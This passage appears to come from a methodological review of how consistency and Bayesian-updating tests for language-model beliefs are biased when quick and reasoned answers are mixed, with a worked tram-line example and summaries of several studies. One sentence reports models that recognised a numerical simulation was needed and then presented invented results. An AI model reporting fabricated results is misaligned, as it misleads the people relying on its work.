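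The correction requires at least three readings and assumes that the errors at different steps are independent. It would not remove an error that repeats at every step, such as a judge's dislike of a certain style of argument. It also doesn't correct for the difference in scale between snap and reasoned reports. If the first two readings were snap reports and the third a reasoned report, the corrected score would be 1/*c* − 1 whatever the noise. In the last row of the table, the correction would move the score from −0.10 to +0.25. This would remove the error from noise but leave the error from scale, so a reader who thought the correction had fixed both would be confident that entrenchment had occurred when it had not.

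### A constant gap

Suppose instead that every snap report is 0.10 below the belief. A model that believes 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 gives snap reports of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. The change from report to belief is always +0.10, so the fitted line is flat and the Martingale Score is zero. Adding a constant to *s* changes neither its variance nor its covariance with *b*, so the error affects only the intercept.

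The simplest other test of the martingale property does detect the rise. It checks whether the average change over all questions differs from zero. Here the average is +0.10. With a hundred questions and a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is 0.01, so the average is ten standard errors from zero. A researcher would confidently conclude that reasoning makes the model more inclined to answer yes.

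Whether a scale error affects the average change depends on where the compression is centered. If quick answers are 0.8 times the belief and beliefs average 0.5, the average change is +0.10. If quick answers are instead compressed toward 0.5 by the same factor, the average change is zero. The slope is +0.25 in both cases. A model can fail either test and pass the other without any change of belief.

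These formulas assume the distortion is linear, which can't be right near 0 and 1. If quick answers stretched beliefs by a factor of 1.25 around 0.5, a belief of 0.95 would be reported as 1.06. The distortion has to bend near the ends, so the formulas' error will depend on how many questions have extreme answers.

### A claim and its opposite

Some consistency tests need no notion of earlier and later. The probabilities of a claim and its opposite must sum to 1, and a model can break this rule in a single sitting. The Port Ansel model obeys it in each mode:

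| | Opens by 30 June | Does not open by then | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both snap | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Both reasoned (averages) | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Snap, then reasoned | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Reasoned, then snap | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.24 |

In the mixed rows, the sum of the probabilities differs from 1 by the mode gap, 0.24. When the sum is 0.76, a trader could buy a ticket on each outcome for 76 cents in total and be certain of collecting $1.

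Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, base their score for such failures on this kind of trade. They imagine that the forecaster's probabilities are prices in a market that moves against the trader as she buys, and score the inconsistency by the largest profit that she can guarantee. For a claim with probability *p* and its opposite with probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is

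$$-2 \ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

With *p* = 0.35 and *q* = 0.41, the two square roots are 0.454 and 0.516. They sum to 0.971, which gives a profit of 0.060. Paleka and colleagues count a pair as a failure when the profit is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the profit for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The profit for the mixed tram answers is about six times that threshold. Near 0.5, a gap of about 0.10 between the snap and reasoned answers is enough to fail. A much smaller gap is enough near 0 or 1, where a snap report of 0.02 and a reasoned report of 0.06 on the same claim would fail.

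Their own experiments don't mix modes. Each forecaster is one model with one way of prompting, so GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning and GPT-4o without it count as two forecasters. They put each question to the forecaster separately, and all the probabilities in a pair or larger set come from the same forecaster. One forecaster, o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed the claim-and-opposite check on 58 percent of pairs built from forecasting-site questions and 52 percent of those built from news articles. Switching between quick and reasoned answers could not have caused these failures.

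Some of the inconsistency could come from sampling, though. Suppose we ask the tram model once for the probability of opening and once for the probability of not opening, and it writes a new trace each time. It might focus on the finished track in one trace and answer 0.9 for opening, then focus on delays in the other and answer 0.6 for not opening, for a total of 1.5. If each kind of trace is as likely as in the earlier table for both questions, the two traces are of the same kind with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The other 62 percent of pairs would fail by a wide margin, even though the average answers sum to exactly 1.

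Paleka and colleagues recognize the problem, noting that a forecaster who gives 48 percent on one run and 50 percent on the next isn't worthless. Their second metric allows for random error, but they set the size of that allowance by hand and leave measuring each forecaster's own variability to future work. Their failure rates therefore describe single answers well but are less informative about whether a model's average answers are consistent with each other, which matters more for finding a bias.

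### Movement without evidence

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that compares how far a belief moves with how much uncertainty it loses. For a yes-or-no question with an earlier probability *p* and a later one *q*, the movement is (*q* − *p*)². The uncertainty in a probability is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. If the martingale property holds, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

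For example, the safety inspector's report moves the forecaster's probability from 0.35 to either 0.80 or 0.20. Her expected squared movement is 0.25 × 0.45² + 0.75 × 0.15² = 0.0675. Her uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275 to 0.16 in either case.

If *p* is the snap report (0.35) and *q* is the average reasoned report (0.59), the movement is 0.24² = 0.0576. Uncertainty rises by 0.0144, from 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275 to 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.2419. Excess movement is movement minus the fall in uncertainty, so here it is 0.0576 + 0.0144 = 0.072. Akke and colleagues, who apply the statistic to language models, add up the squared changes for every option, here opening and not opening, which doubles the figure to 0.144. Researchers read a positive excess as over-reaction to evidence, but the tram model received no evidence.

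The sign depends on where the snap report happens to lie. Multiplying out the terms reduces excess movement to

$$(q - p)(1 - 2p)$$

which gives 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072 for the tram line. Suppose that on another question the snap report were 0.80 and the reasoned report 0.90. The excess would be 0.10 × (−0.60) = −0.06, and the conclusion would be that the model entrenches. The expression also shows that averaging the reasoned reports first makes no difference, since *q* enters only in proportion.

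It also ties this statistic to the Martingale Score. Averaging the expression over many questions, with one earlier and one later reading for each, gives

$$\text{average excess} = -2\,\text{Var}(p)\,M + \bar{\Delta}\,(1 - 2\bar{p})$$

When the average change is zero, the average excess is the slope *M* multiplied by −2Var(*p*). In the three-question example, Var(*p*) is 0.0267 and *M* is +0.25, so the average excess is −0.013. Both statistics would wrongly indicate entrenchment, for the same reason. Noise likewise pushes both toward over-reaction, as Akke and colleagues found. In their simulation, the rational agent's excess movement was +0.024 before correction and −0.001 after it. Getting the same result from both tests on the same readings therefore adds very little to what either one shows.

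### Checks against Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the right new belief after a piece of evidence, so it supports a stricter test than the martingale property. The test needs a prior (the belief before the evidence), two likelihoods (how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false) and a posterior (the belief after the evidence). The rule combines the first three into a predicted posterior:

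$$\text{posterior} = \frac{\text{prior} \times L_{\text{true}}}{\text{prior} \times L_{\text{true}} + (1 - \text{prior}) \times L_{\text{false}}}$$

In the inspector example, the numbers imply that a favorable report has a probability of 0.571 if the line will open on time and 0.077 if it won't. With a prior of 0.35, 0.35 × 0.571 = 0.200 and 0.65 × 0.077 = 0.050, so the posterior after a favorable report is 0.200/0.250 = 0.80. An unfavorable report has probabilities of 0.429 and 0.923, which give a posterior of 0.20. Combining the same likelihoods with the reasoned prior of 0.59 gives a second coherent set of numbers.

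| | Prior | After a favorable report | After an unfavorable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Reasoned | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.40 |

The model updates perfectly in both modes. But if the researcher takes the prior from a snap report and the posteriors from reasoned ones, the model's belief seems to rise from 0.35 to 0.91 on good news, when it should have reached 0.80. It also seems to rise to 0.40 on bad news.

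In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset and randomly split each patient's measurements into two parts. The model saw one part and judged whether the patient had diabetes, then saw the other part and judged again. They also used the model's likelihoods to calculate what its second judgment should have been.

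They report that the elicited posterior differed from the correct update of the prior by up to 30 percent on average. The detailed results give the gap as a mean squared difference, which was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other models. They take square roots and describe these as mismatches of about 24 percent for Llama and 50 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst model. Squaring gives more weight to large misses, so an average miss of 30 points and a root-mean-square miss of 50 could describe the same data if a minority of patients had very large misses.

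A mode gap might explain this, depending on how Pal and colleagues obtained each number. The table includes their betting experiment, which used questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site.

| Quantity | How they obtained it | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for diabetes | The model may write only T or F, and they read the token probabilities | Immediate |
| Posterior for diabetes | Same request in a second turn, with the other measurements | Immediate |
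| The two likelihoods | The paper names no method | Unknown |
| Belief on a Metaculus question, version 1 | Token probabilities for T or F | Immediate |
| Belief on a Metaculus question, version 2 | The model states a probability after finishing its analysis | Reasoned |
| Bet on the same question | The model sees the market price and may reason before betting | Reasoned, if the model takes the option |

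The prior and posterior were elicited the same way, so the simplest kind of mixing is not behind the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason in a hidden trace before writing its one character, but it could do so both times. The likelihoods may be less comparable. Whether a patient has diabetes is a yes-or-no question, while a likelihood here is the probability of a particular set of measurements, such as a glucose level and an age, and models may well use a different scale to estimate it. Any such error carries over to the predicted posterior. If the tram model gave likelihoods of 0.50 and 0.20 instead of 0.571 and 0.077, the prediction after a favorable report would fall from 0.80 to 0.57, and a sound posterior of 0.80 would look badly wrong.

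One of their findings doesn't depend on the likelihoods. For every model except GPT-4o, the posterior predicted the actual diagnosis less accurately than the prior did, even though the model had more information by then. The prior and posterior come from the same kind of request, so this is good evidence of a real fault in how these models used new measurements. The one remaining difference is that the posterior came in a second turn, after the model's own first answer. The models are also old, and three were small.

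One version of the betting experiment mixes modes. Pal and colleagues gave each model a market price and asked it to bet in line with its own estimate. They found that no model bet on the side its stated belief implied more than 79 percent of the time, and that the GPT models often bet against their beliefs in most cases. In the tram question, if the market price is 0.50, the snap report of 0.35 implies a bet against an on-time opening. A model that reasons before betting and reaches 0.59 will bet on an on-time opening, and the researcher will record it as acting against its belief.

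When Pal and colleagues changed the betting goal from maximizing expected money to maximizing its logarithm, the directions of the bets still correlated at around 85 to 90 percent. A gap between quick and reasoned answers would produce bets like these, which agree with each other but disagree with an immediate answer. But bets matched stated beliefs at most 79 percent of the time even when the model stated its belief after analysis, so a switch from quick to reasoned answers can't be the whole explanation. The remaining inconsistency could come from sampling noise between two separate traces, from the market price, which the models saw only when betting, or from a real failure to act on beliefs.

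One of Paleka and colleagues' checks, a relative of Bayes' rule, tests whether the probability of two events both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Suppose the tram model gives the line a 0.6 chance of carrying 10,000 passengers in its first month if it opens on time. The snap probability of both events is 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21, and the reasoned one is 0.59 × 0.6 = 0.354. Checking one against the other gives a guaranteed profit of 0.026, over twice the failure limit. Across the forecasters that did better than chance, violations of this rule correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites. For the claim-and-opposite check, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues propose using consistency to rank forecasters before the outcomes are known. It helps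 that they kept each forecaster to one mode, since one that mixed modes could rank badly because of a gap that doesn't reflect its accuracy.

### Correlations and slopes

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is less sensitive to some of these errors. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, work with the logarithm of the odds between two options. In this form, Bayes' rule says that the change in log odds should equal the log of the likelihood ratio:

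$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

The left side is the observed update from evidence *x*, and the right side is the expected update. The coefficient is the correlation between the two over many pairs of options and pieces of evidence, so a model that updates perfectly would score 1.

Imran and colleagues read every quantity from the token probabilities of models that had only been pre-trained to predict text. The models wrote no reasoning, so the test did not mix quick answers with reasoned ones. The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for versions of Llama and Qwen with roughly 8 and 15 billion parameters. It rose with the logarithm of model size, with a correlation of 0.91 across the models tested.

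Mixing modes would damage this metric in a different way. In the tram example, going from 0.35 to 0.59 adds 0.98 to the log odds, the same change that would come from evidence 2.7 times as likely if the line opens as if it doesn't. If the gap were 0.98 on every question, each observed update would be too high by that amount and the correlation would not change, though a measure of average error would rise sharply. If the gap varied from question to question, it would add scatter and lower the correlation, making the model look less coherent than it is.

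A correlation ignores scale, so it can also hide a fault. Imran and colleagues also fitted a line to observed against expected updates, which would have a slope of 1 for a perfect updater. The slopes they list lie between about 0.30 and 0.48, so even the models with the highest coefficients moved less than half as far as Bayes' rule implies. They call this under-updating, aren't sure why it happens, and note that the slope was lower when the evidence was less probable. The cause might be real caution, or it might be a difference in scale between two uses of token probabilities, since the expected update comes from the probability of a whole phrase of evidence and the observed update from that of a short option name. As with the Martingale Score, the slope alone isn't enough to tell whether a departure from the ideal value comes from the model's updating or from the scales of the two readings.

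## Experiments that change only the way of asking

The damage from mixed readings depends on how far a model's quick answers are from its reasoned ones on average, and on whether the two sets are equally spread out. An experimenter can measure both by keeping the questions fixed and changing only the way of asking. Few researchers have set out to do this, but several studies with other aims include a suitable comparison.

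### Stated probabilities with and without a trace

The most direct measurement comes from a side experiment in *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), a study of how models revise everyday judgments. Each item gives a photo caption and asks how likely a statement about the scene is. Other versions add a sentence that makes the statement more or less likely. Jhang put 30 items, in five versions each, to two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Each model answered all 150 questions twice, once with only a probability and once after two to four sentences of step-by-step reasoning. The reasoned probabilities were lower on average, by 2.37 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 1.83 for GPT-4.1 mini.

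These mode gaps are about −0.02, a tenth the size of the gap in the tram example and in the opposite direction. They may not be distinguishable from zero. If the differences on individual questions had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 150 would have a standard error of 1.2 points, and more in practice because the questions come in groups of five. The prompt for the direct answer also fixed only the format of the last line, so a model could have written a few sentences first. If some direct answers did contain reasoning, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

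The average gap can also be small because larger gaps in opposite directions cancel. For GPT-4o mini, the share of answers at the extremes of the scale fell from 13.3 percent without reasoning to 8.7 percent with it, and for GPT-4.1 mini it fell from 18.0 to 10.7 percent. Reasoning apparently lowered some very high probabilities and raised some very low ones. The quick answers were too far apart (*c* above 1 in the last section's terms), and a researcher who mixed the two modes would tend to find over-reaction.

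A task with a known right answer gives the opposite result. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models a written record of coin tosses and asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred. They computed each model's quick estimate as the probability-weighted average over the numbers from 0 to 100, the same average that defines the snap report *S*(*x*). After 64 tosses, a reasoner with no prior opinion about the coin should raise its estimate by 0.97 points for each one-point rise in the share of heads. In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the estimate rose by between 0.02 and 0.32 points. Even at 0.32, a model's estimates for coins that landed heads 75 percent and 25 percent of the time differ by only 16 points, when they should differ by about 48. When one of the three, Qwen3-8B, wrote a reasoning trace first, its estimate rose by 0.84 points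 for each one-point rise.

In the formula for the Martingale Score, a quick slope of at most 0.32 and a reasoned slope of 0.84 give a *c* of at most 0.38 and a score without noise of at least 0.84/0.32 − 1 = +1.6. That is about forty times the average that He and colleagues found for step-by-step reasoning on forecasting questions, so a researcher would diagnose extreme entrenchment even though the model had only counted the heads.

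The distortion can differ between models and between wordings of the question. Without any written reasoning, Qwen3-32B had a slope of 0.59 and the newer Qwen3.8-27B had a slope of 0.97, so a reasoning trace would have almost nothing to correct in the newer model. When Li and colleagues asked the three small models for the probability that the next toss would be heads, the slopes rose to between 0.43 and 0.66, although both questions have the same correct answer.

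### A forecaster that has mostly decided in advance

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared the two modes on questions about real events. They used Eternis-Forecaster 32B, which the company Eternis trained for forecasting. The model received news articles and a question, then gave a short answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer was right. To get a forced answer, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block after the prompt and opened the answer field, so the model had to answer immediately. They drew ten forced and ten ordinary responses to each question.

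| Question set | Questions | Forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer | Rank correlation between forced and reasoned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 302 | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 491 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 330 | 56% | 0.78 |

Stated confidence hardly depended on whether the answer was forced or reasoned. When the researchers plotted each question's average forced confidence against its average reasoned confidence, the points lay along the diagonal with no systematic shift. Mixing the two readings for this model would therefore cause little error in the average change.

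However, this comparison doesn't quite measure a mode gap. The forced answer differed from the usual one on a third of the test questions, so the two confidences on those questions are for different answers, as with the two closing dates for the horse tram. The probability of any one answer could therefore have changed a lot even where points lie on the diagonal.

Stated confidence may also respond little to any change. Sarfati and colleagues varied the sampling randomness of the smaller Eternis-Forecaster 8B. Its average stated confidence stayed near 50 percent while the agreement among its answers to a question fell from 66 to 30 percent. If the 32B model behaves similarly, its matching confidences are weaker evidence of a stable belief than they appear.

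Token probabilities from the 32B model did change. The researchers read the probability of each candidate answer at the point where the answer begins, once after the empty reasoning block and once after the model's own trace. Reasoning concentrated probability on the leading candidate for about two-thirds of the test questions. Reasoning therefore raised confidence as measured by token probabilities, but hardly raised the confidence the model reported when asked.

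Reasoning seldom corrected a wrong forecast. When the forced answer to a test question was wrong, the model's answer after reasoning was correct in 4 percent of cases, the same wrong answer in 72 percent, and a different wrong answer in the rest. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.9 percentage points on the test set, and by less on the other two sets. The articles may explain part of this. The 8B model was right on 86 to 94 percent of questions whose articles mentioned the correct answer, and on only 26 to 33 percent of the others. Finding an answer in a supplied article may need little written reasoning, and reasoning cannot supply a name that the model has no reason to consider. Written reasoning could matter more on a question like the tram line, where the model has to weigh several delays.

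### Confidence read from inside the model

Sarfati and colleagues also tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) rather than its words. These probes predicted whether the final answer would be right. On the 8B forecaster, probes that read only the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe they chose, which reads late in the trace, scored 0.756, and the model's own stated confidence scored 0.758. Most of what separates right answers from wrong ones is therefore already present before the trace begins, which fits the forced-answer results on the 32B model.

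The probe was better calibrated than stated confidence, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right 70 percent of the time, and at about 0.75 it was right 44 percent of the time. The difference was larger on two models not trained for this forecasting task, with errors of 0.054 against 0.287 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.102 against 0.255 for GLM-4.5-Air.

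Part of this advantage arises because the researchers fitted the probe to thousands of answers already marked right or wrong but made no such correction to the model's stated confidence. On mathematics problems, they also tested a model whose training had rewarded accurate confidence, and they recalibrated its stated confidence too. The stated confidence then had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones better (0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative).

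Another experiment tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects what moves its forecast. The researchers removed one news article at a time and checked how the 8B model's stated probability and reasoning changed. The probability moved by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23 percent), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two samples from the same prompt, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the shift. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5 percent of those 107 cases.

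### Accuracy and agreement

Most comparisons of reasoning modes measure answer quality. They cannot establish the direction of the gap between quick and reasoned answers, but they show whether the reasoned answer is good enough to use as the reference.

Reasoning clearly changes the answer when there is something to calculate. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an invented world with eight classes of protein, a prior, and the exact probabilities of every experimental result. After each of up to six experiments, the model stated its updated probabilities, which were compared with the exact answer from Bayes' rule. Without reasoning, all five models were far off after a few experiments, and their final probability for the true class was more than 30 points below that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner choosing its own experiments. The newer models often picked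 the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability, so the gap between quick and reasoned answers would have no single direction.

With reasoning switched on, the three models that support it came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, matched the ideal reasoner throughout. But in a harder version of the world, which requires a numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with reasoning alone. Filbry and colleagues describe models that correctly identified the need for a simulation and then reported invented results. When Gemini could run Python code, it matched the ideal reasoner again.

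Extra reasoning does less for questions that depend on recall. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as how many Americans have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They requested an estimate and a 95 percent interval for each, and ran nine of the models at low, medium and high reasoning effort where the settings allowed. Effort had almost no correlation with the size of the error in those nine models (−0.013). The intervals contained the true value between 9 and 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and effort. The intervals widened with effort, but not enough to improve coverage significantly.

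One result from Hobor and colleagues shows how missing answers can look like an effect of reasoning. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a Chinese reasoning model, had a median error of 5.9 percent at low effort and 24.2 percent at high effort, so more reasoning seemed to make it worse. At low effort it ran out of tokens before answering on 88.8 percent of the questions, and the 45 or so it did answer were probably easier. They attribute the apparent advantage of low effort to this selection. Researchers measuring a mode gap face the same problem whenever one mode fails more often, so they should compare only questions answered in both.

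Effort has a similarly weak effect on everyday judgments. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* compared thinking budgets of 512 and 4,096 tokens for Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, according to Jhang, found no significant difference. In Jhang's own data, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave extreme answers (5 percent or less, or 95 percent or more) to 38.8 percent of questions at low effort and 32.3 percent at high effort. The difference is in the same direction as for the two older OpenAI models, although low effort still allows some reasoning.

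Some researchers measure confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. This measure also depends on the mode. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode, and Althoubi computed the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match.

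That chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), with a median rise of 0.133. For the 8B model on one mathematics set, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509. The reasoning mode makes fewer errors, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, and the chance rose in all nine comparisons with enough data. Suppose the Port Ansel model is asked eight times when the old horse tram closed, and its most common answer is wrong in both modes. It might give that answer three times without reasoning and six times with it. A researcher who measured belief by agreement would record belief in a false claim rising from 0.375 to 0.75, but the rise might partly reflect a habit of the reasoning mode rather than anything the model had worked out about the tram.

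Token probabilities can fail more severely. In the 8B model, a high probability for the answer's tokens was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. Rescaling of the kind *c* describes cannot correct this reversal.

### One conversation or several

A researcher who needs two probabilities can ask for both in one conversation or ask for each in a separate conversation. Filbry and colleagues compared these methods using questions about future events from ForecastBench. They checked whether a model gives the same probability to two descriptions of one event, whether its probabilities for all the possible outcomes sum to 1, and whether it ever gives a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one that contains it. For Port Ansel, the model would fail the last check if it gave 0.40 to an opening by 31 May and 0.35 to an opening by 30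 June.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5-32B on 30 scenarios, ten for each of three checks. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and check. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, Gemini's failure rate dropped to 10 percent, and Gemma failed in one scenario out of 30.

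Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation, shared across conversations, to apply them to. Sampling probably causes some of the failures too, because each conversation produces a separate trace, and separate traces were enough to make most pairs of tram answers fail.

Coherence within a conversation also has a simple explanation. Once the model has written 0.35 for an on-time opening, it can subtract from 1 to get 0.65 for the opposite, so the second number reflects the first answer as much as the model's opinion about the tram. Similarly, when a researcher asks for a snap report and then a reasoned one in the same conversation, the model may stay close to its earlier number, which would make the mode gap look smaller than it is. Using separate conversations, with several samples in each, avoids this but makes every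 single answer noisier.

### One number or several

Researchers who worry that models give too many extreme answers sometimes ask for several estimates at once. In the main part of *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang asked models either for one probability or for five, each with a weight for how likely the model rated it, and took the weighted average of the five. The experiment covered 15 model configurations, with 240 caption-and-statement pairs for two small local models and 120 for the rest.

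The five-estimate format made answers less extreme in all 15 configurations. It also made most models respond less to new information, which Jhang measured by how far the probability moved in the expected direction after a sentence that strengthened or weakened the statement.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
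|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 points | 22.5 points |

A change of format can therefore bias a consistency test as much as a change of mode. Suppose the five-estimate format shrinks differences between questions by the same proportion as it shrinks movement on a single question. If a researcher used five estimates for earlier beliefs and one for later beliefs, the Martingale Score for Qwen3-8B would be 18.6/10.7 − 1 = +0.74 with no change in belief. It would be +0.11 for GPT-6.1 Sol and roughly zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These items have no correct probabilities, so the data can't show which format is more accurate.

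*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used problems that have correct answers. Some required applying Bayes' rule to information in a short story. Others described two groups and asked for the overall chance of success, giving the groups' success rates in one version and their failure rates in another. Four models answered in four formats, and the table gives the average over the models in percentage points.

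| Format | Error on Bayes' rule problems | Error on group problems | Difference between the two wordings of a group problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Short written arithmetic, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Written arithmetic almost eliminated the errors. The last column shows that the models gave the same answer to both wordings after arithmetic, but their quick answers differed by 9.22 points on average. The mode gap between quick and reasoned answers must therefore have differed by the same amount depending on whether the question mentioned successes or failures. A model's average gap depends partly on how the experimenter phrased the questions.

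On the Bayes' rule problems, asking for weights raised the error by 2.75 points compared with asking for five unweighted estimates. The error rose because the request for weights led the models to write different numbers. When Jhang ignored the weights and took a plain average of the same five numbers, the error changed by only 0.05 points.

Not every kind of reasoning helped every model. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Jhang had models fill in three lines, giving the starting probability, the shift from the evidence and the final estimate. This format reduced the error on the Bayes' rule problems from 24.1 to 16.7 points for Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model from NVIDIA, but increased it from 15.7 to 25.4 points for GPT-4o mini. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was within half a point of the correct answer on average in every format. The format of the request may matter most for models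 that have to answer before working through the problem.

When there are many possibilities, a model can be asked for the probability of every one or only of the most likely ones. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite play a chess variant in which the opponent can secretly transfer the king's royal status to another piece. On each turn, the model gave probabilities for which piece held it. Its responses were valid 90.4 percent of the time when it had to name only its leading candidates and put the remaining probability under "other", but 24.6 percent of the time when it had to list every surviving piece. Most of the invalid lists left out a piece or included a captured one. When Joshi supplied the list of pieces and asked for a probability beside each name, the responses were reliably well formed, but changing the order of the list moved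 about 18 points of probability from some pieces to others.

Joshi also reran the experiment on one day with the same model name but a rebuilt setup that differed in six components, including the prompt and the connection to the model. The score that compares the model with uniform guessing shifted by 0.043. The model's original shortfall against uniform guessing, measured on new games with the old setup, was 0.053. Two published numbers for the same hosted model can therefore differ because of software that was not the subject of either paper.

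### The size and direction of the gap

Only a few of these experiments can give the sign of a mode gap.

| Study | Quantity measured | Evidence about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Jhang, everyday statements | Reasoned minus direct probability for a fixed claim | −2.37 and −1.83 points in two older models |
| Li and colleagues | Slope of the estimate on a known record | Reasoned estimates much further apart in Qwen3-8B |
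| Sarfati and colleagues | Confidence in the model's own answer, forced and reasoned | No systematic shift, but the answers sometimes differ |
| Filbry and colleagues | Distance from the exact posterior | Quick answers both too high and too low |
| Jhang, problems with answers | Size of the error | Large quick errors, sign not reported |
| Hobor and colleagues | Accuracy and interval coverage | None |
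| Althoubi | Agreement among wrong answers | None for stated probabilities |
| Joshi | Valid responses and accuracy by format | None, as reasoning was not the variable |

The direction in which reasoning changes answers seems to depend on the task. When the prompt contains evidence that takes work to combine, as with the coin tosses, a small model's quick answers stay too close together and reasoning spreads them out. On everyday statements, reasoning pulled extreme answers inward and lowered the average slightly. The forecasting model's stated confidence hardly changed. A researcher who mixed quick and reasoned answers could therefore find false entrenchment on the coin tosses, false over-reaction on everyday statements and very little of either on forecasts.

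A model's confidence in its own answer may follow a different pattern. Althoubi cites Fu and colleagues, who found that step-by-step reasoning raises confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones, and Mei and colleagues, who found that reasoning-trained models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply. A rise in confidence is a mode gap only if the answer stays the same.

The missing experiment would ask current models about the same fixed claims with reasoning on and off, sampling each mode many times. Kim and Kang list reasoning before the answer among the conditions they did not test. Jhang planned to run Qwen3-8B with reasoning on but dropped that arm before the main study. If gaps on individual questions had a standard deviation of 15 points, measuring an average gap of two points with a standard error of half a point would take about 900 questions. These would include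 claims phrased both affirmatively and negatively, to reveal a general tendency to say yes.

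## Having a second model read the reasoning

Researchers can avoid mixing quick and reasoned answers by having one judge read the whole trace and assign both the earlier and the later probability. The tested model doesn't have to stop and report a number, so the measurement can't disturb its reasoning. But each number depends on how the judge reads the text as well as on what the tested model wrote.

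### From a trace to a pair of beliefs

He and colleagues used this procedure:

1. They told the tested model to think step by step and to leave an empty line between steps.
2. They split the output at the empty lines and listed the steps, each with an empty field for a probability. The list began with a blank item.
3. They gave GPT-4o the question and the whole list, and had it fill in every field with a number from 0 to 1 in a single reply. Each number was the probability of "yes" after that step and all the steps before it. The blank item recorded GPT-4o's opinion before it took any step into account.
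4. They took an earlier and a later number from the same list and fitted the regression line over many questions.

For the tram question, the judge's list might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Step in the trace | Judge's probability after it |
|---|---|
| (blank) | 0.50 |
| The track is finished and test trams are running. | 0.62 |
| Safety approval could still delay the opening. | 0.55 |
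| The operator applied early, so 30 June looks realistic. | 0.70 |

The belief rises by 0.08 from the first written step to the last, and changes by +0.12, −0.07 and +0.15 between neighboring items.

He et al. preferred a judge because language models are often poorly calibrated, both in their token probabilities and in the confidence they state. They also noted that there is not yet a settled way to read a model's internal belief, and that users respond to the text a model writes.

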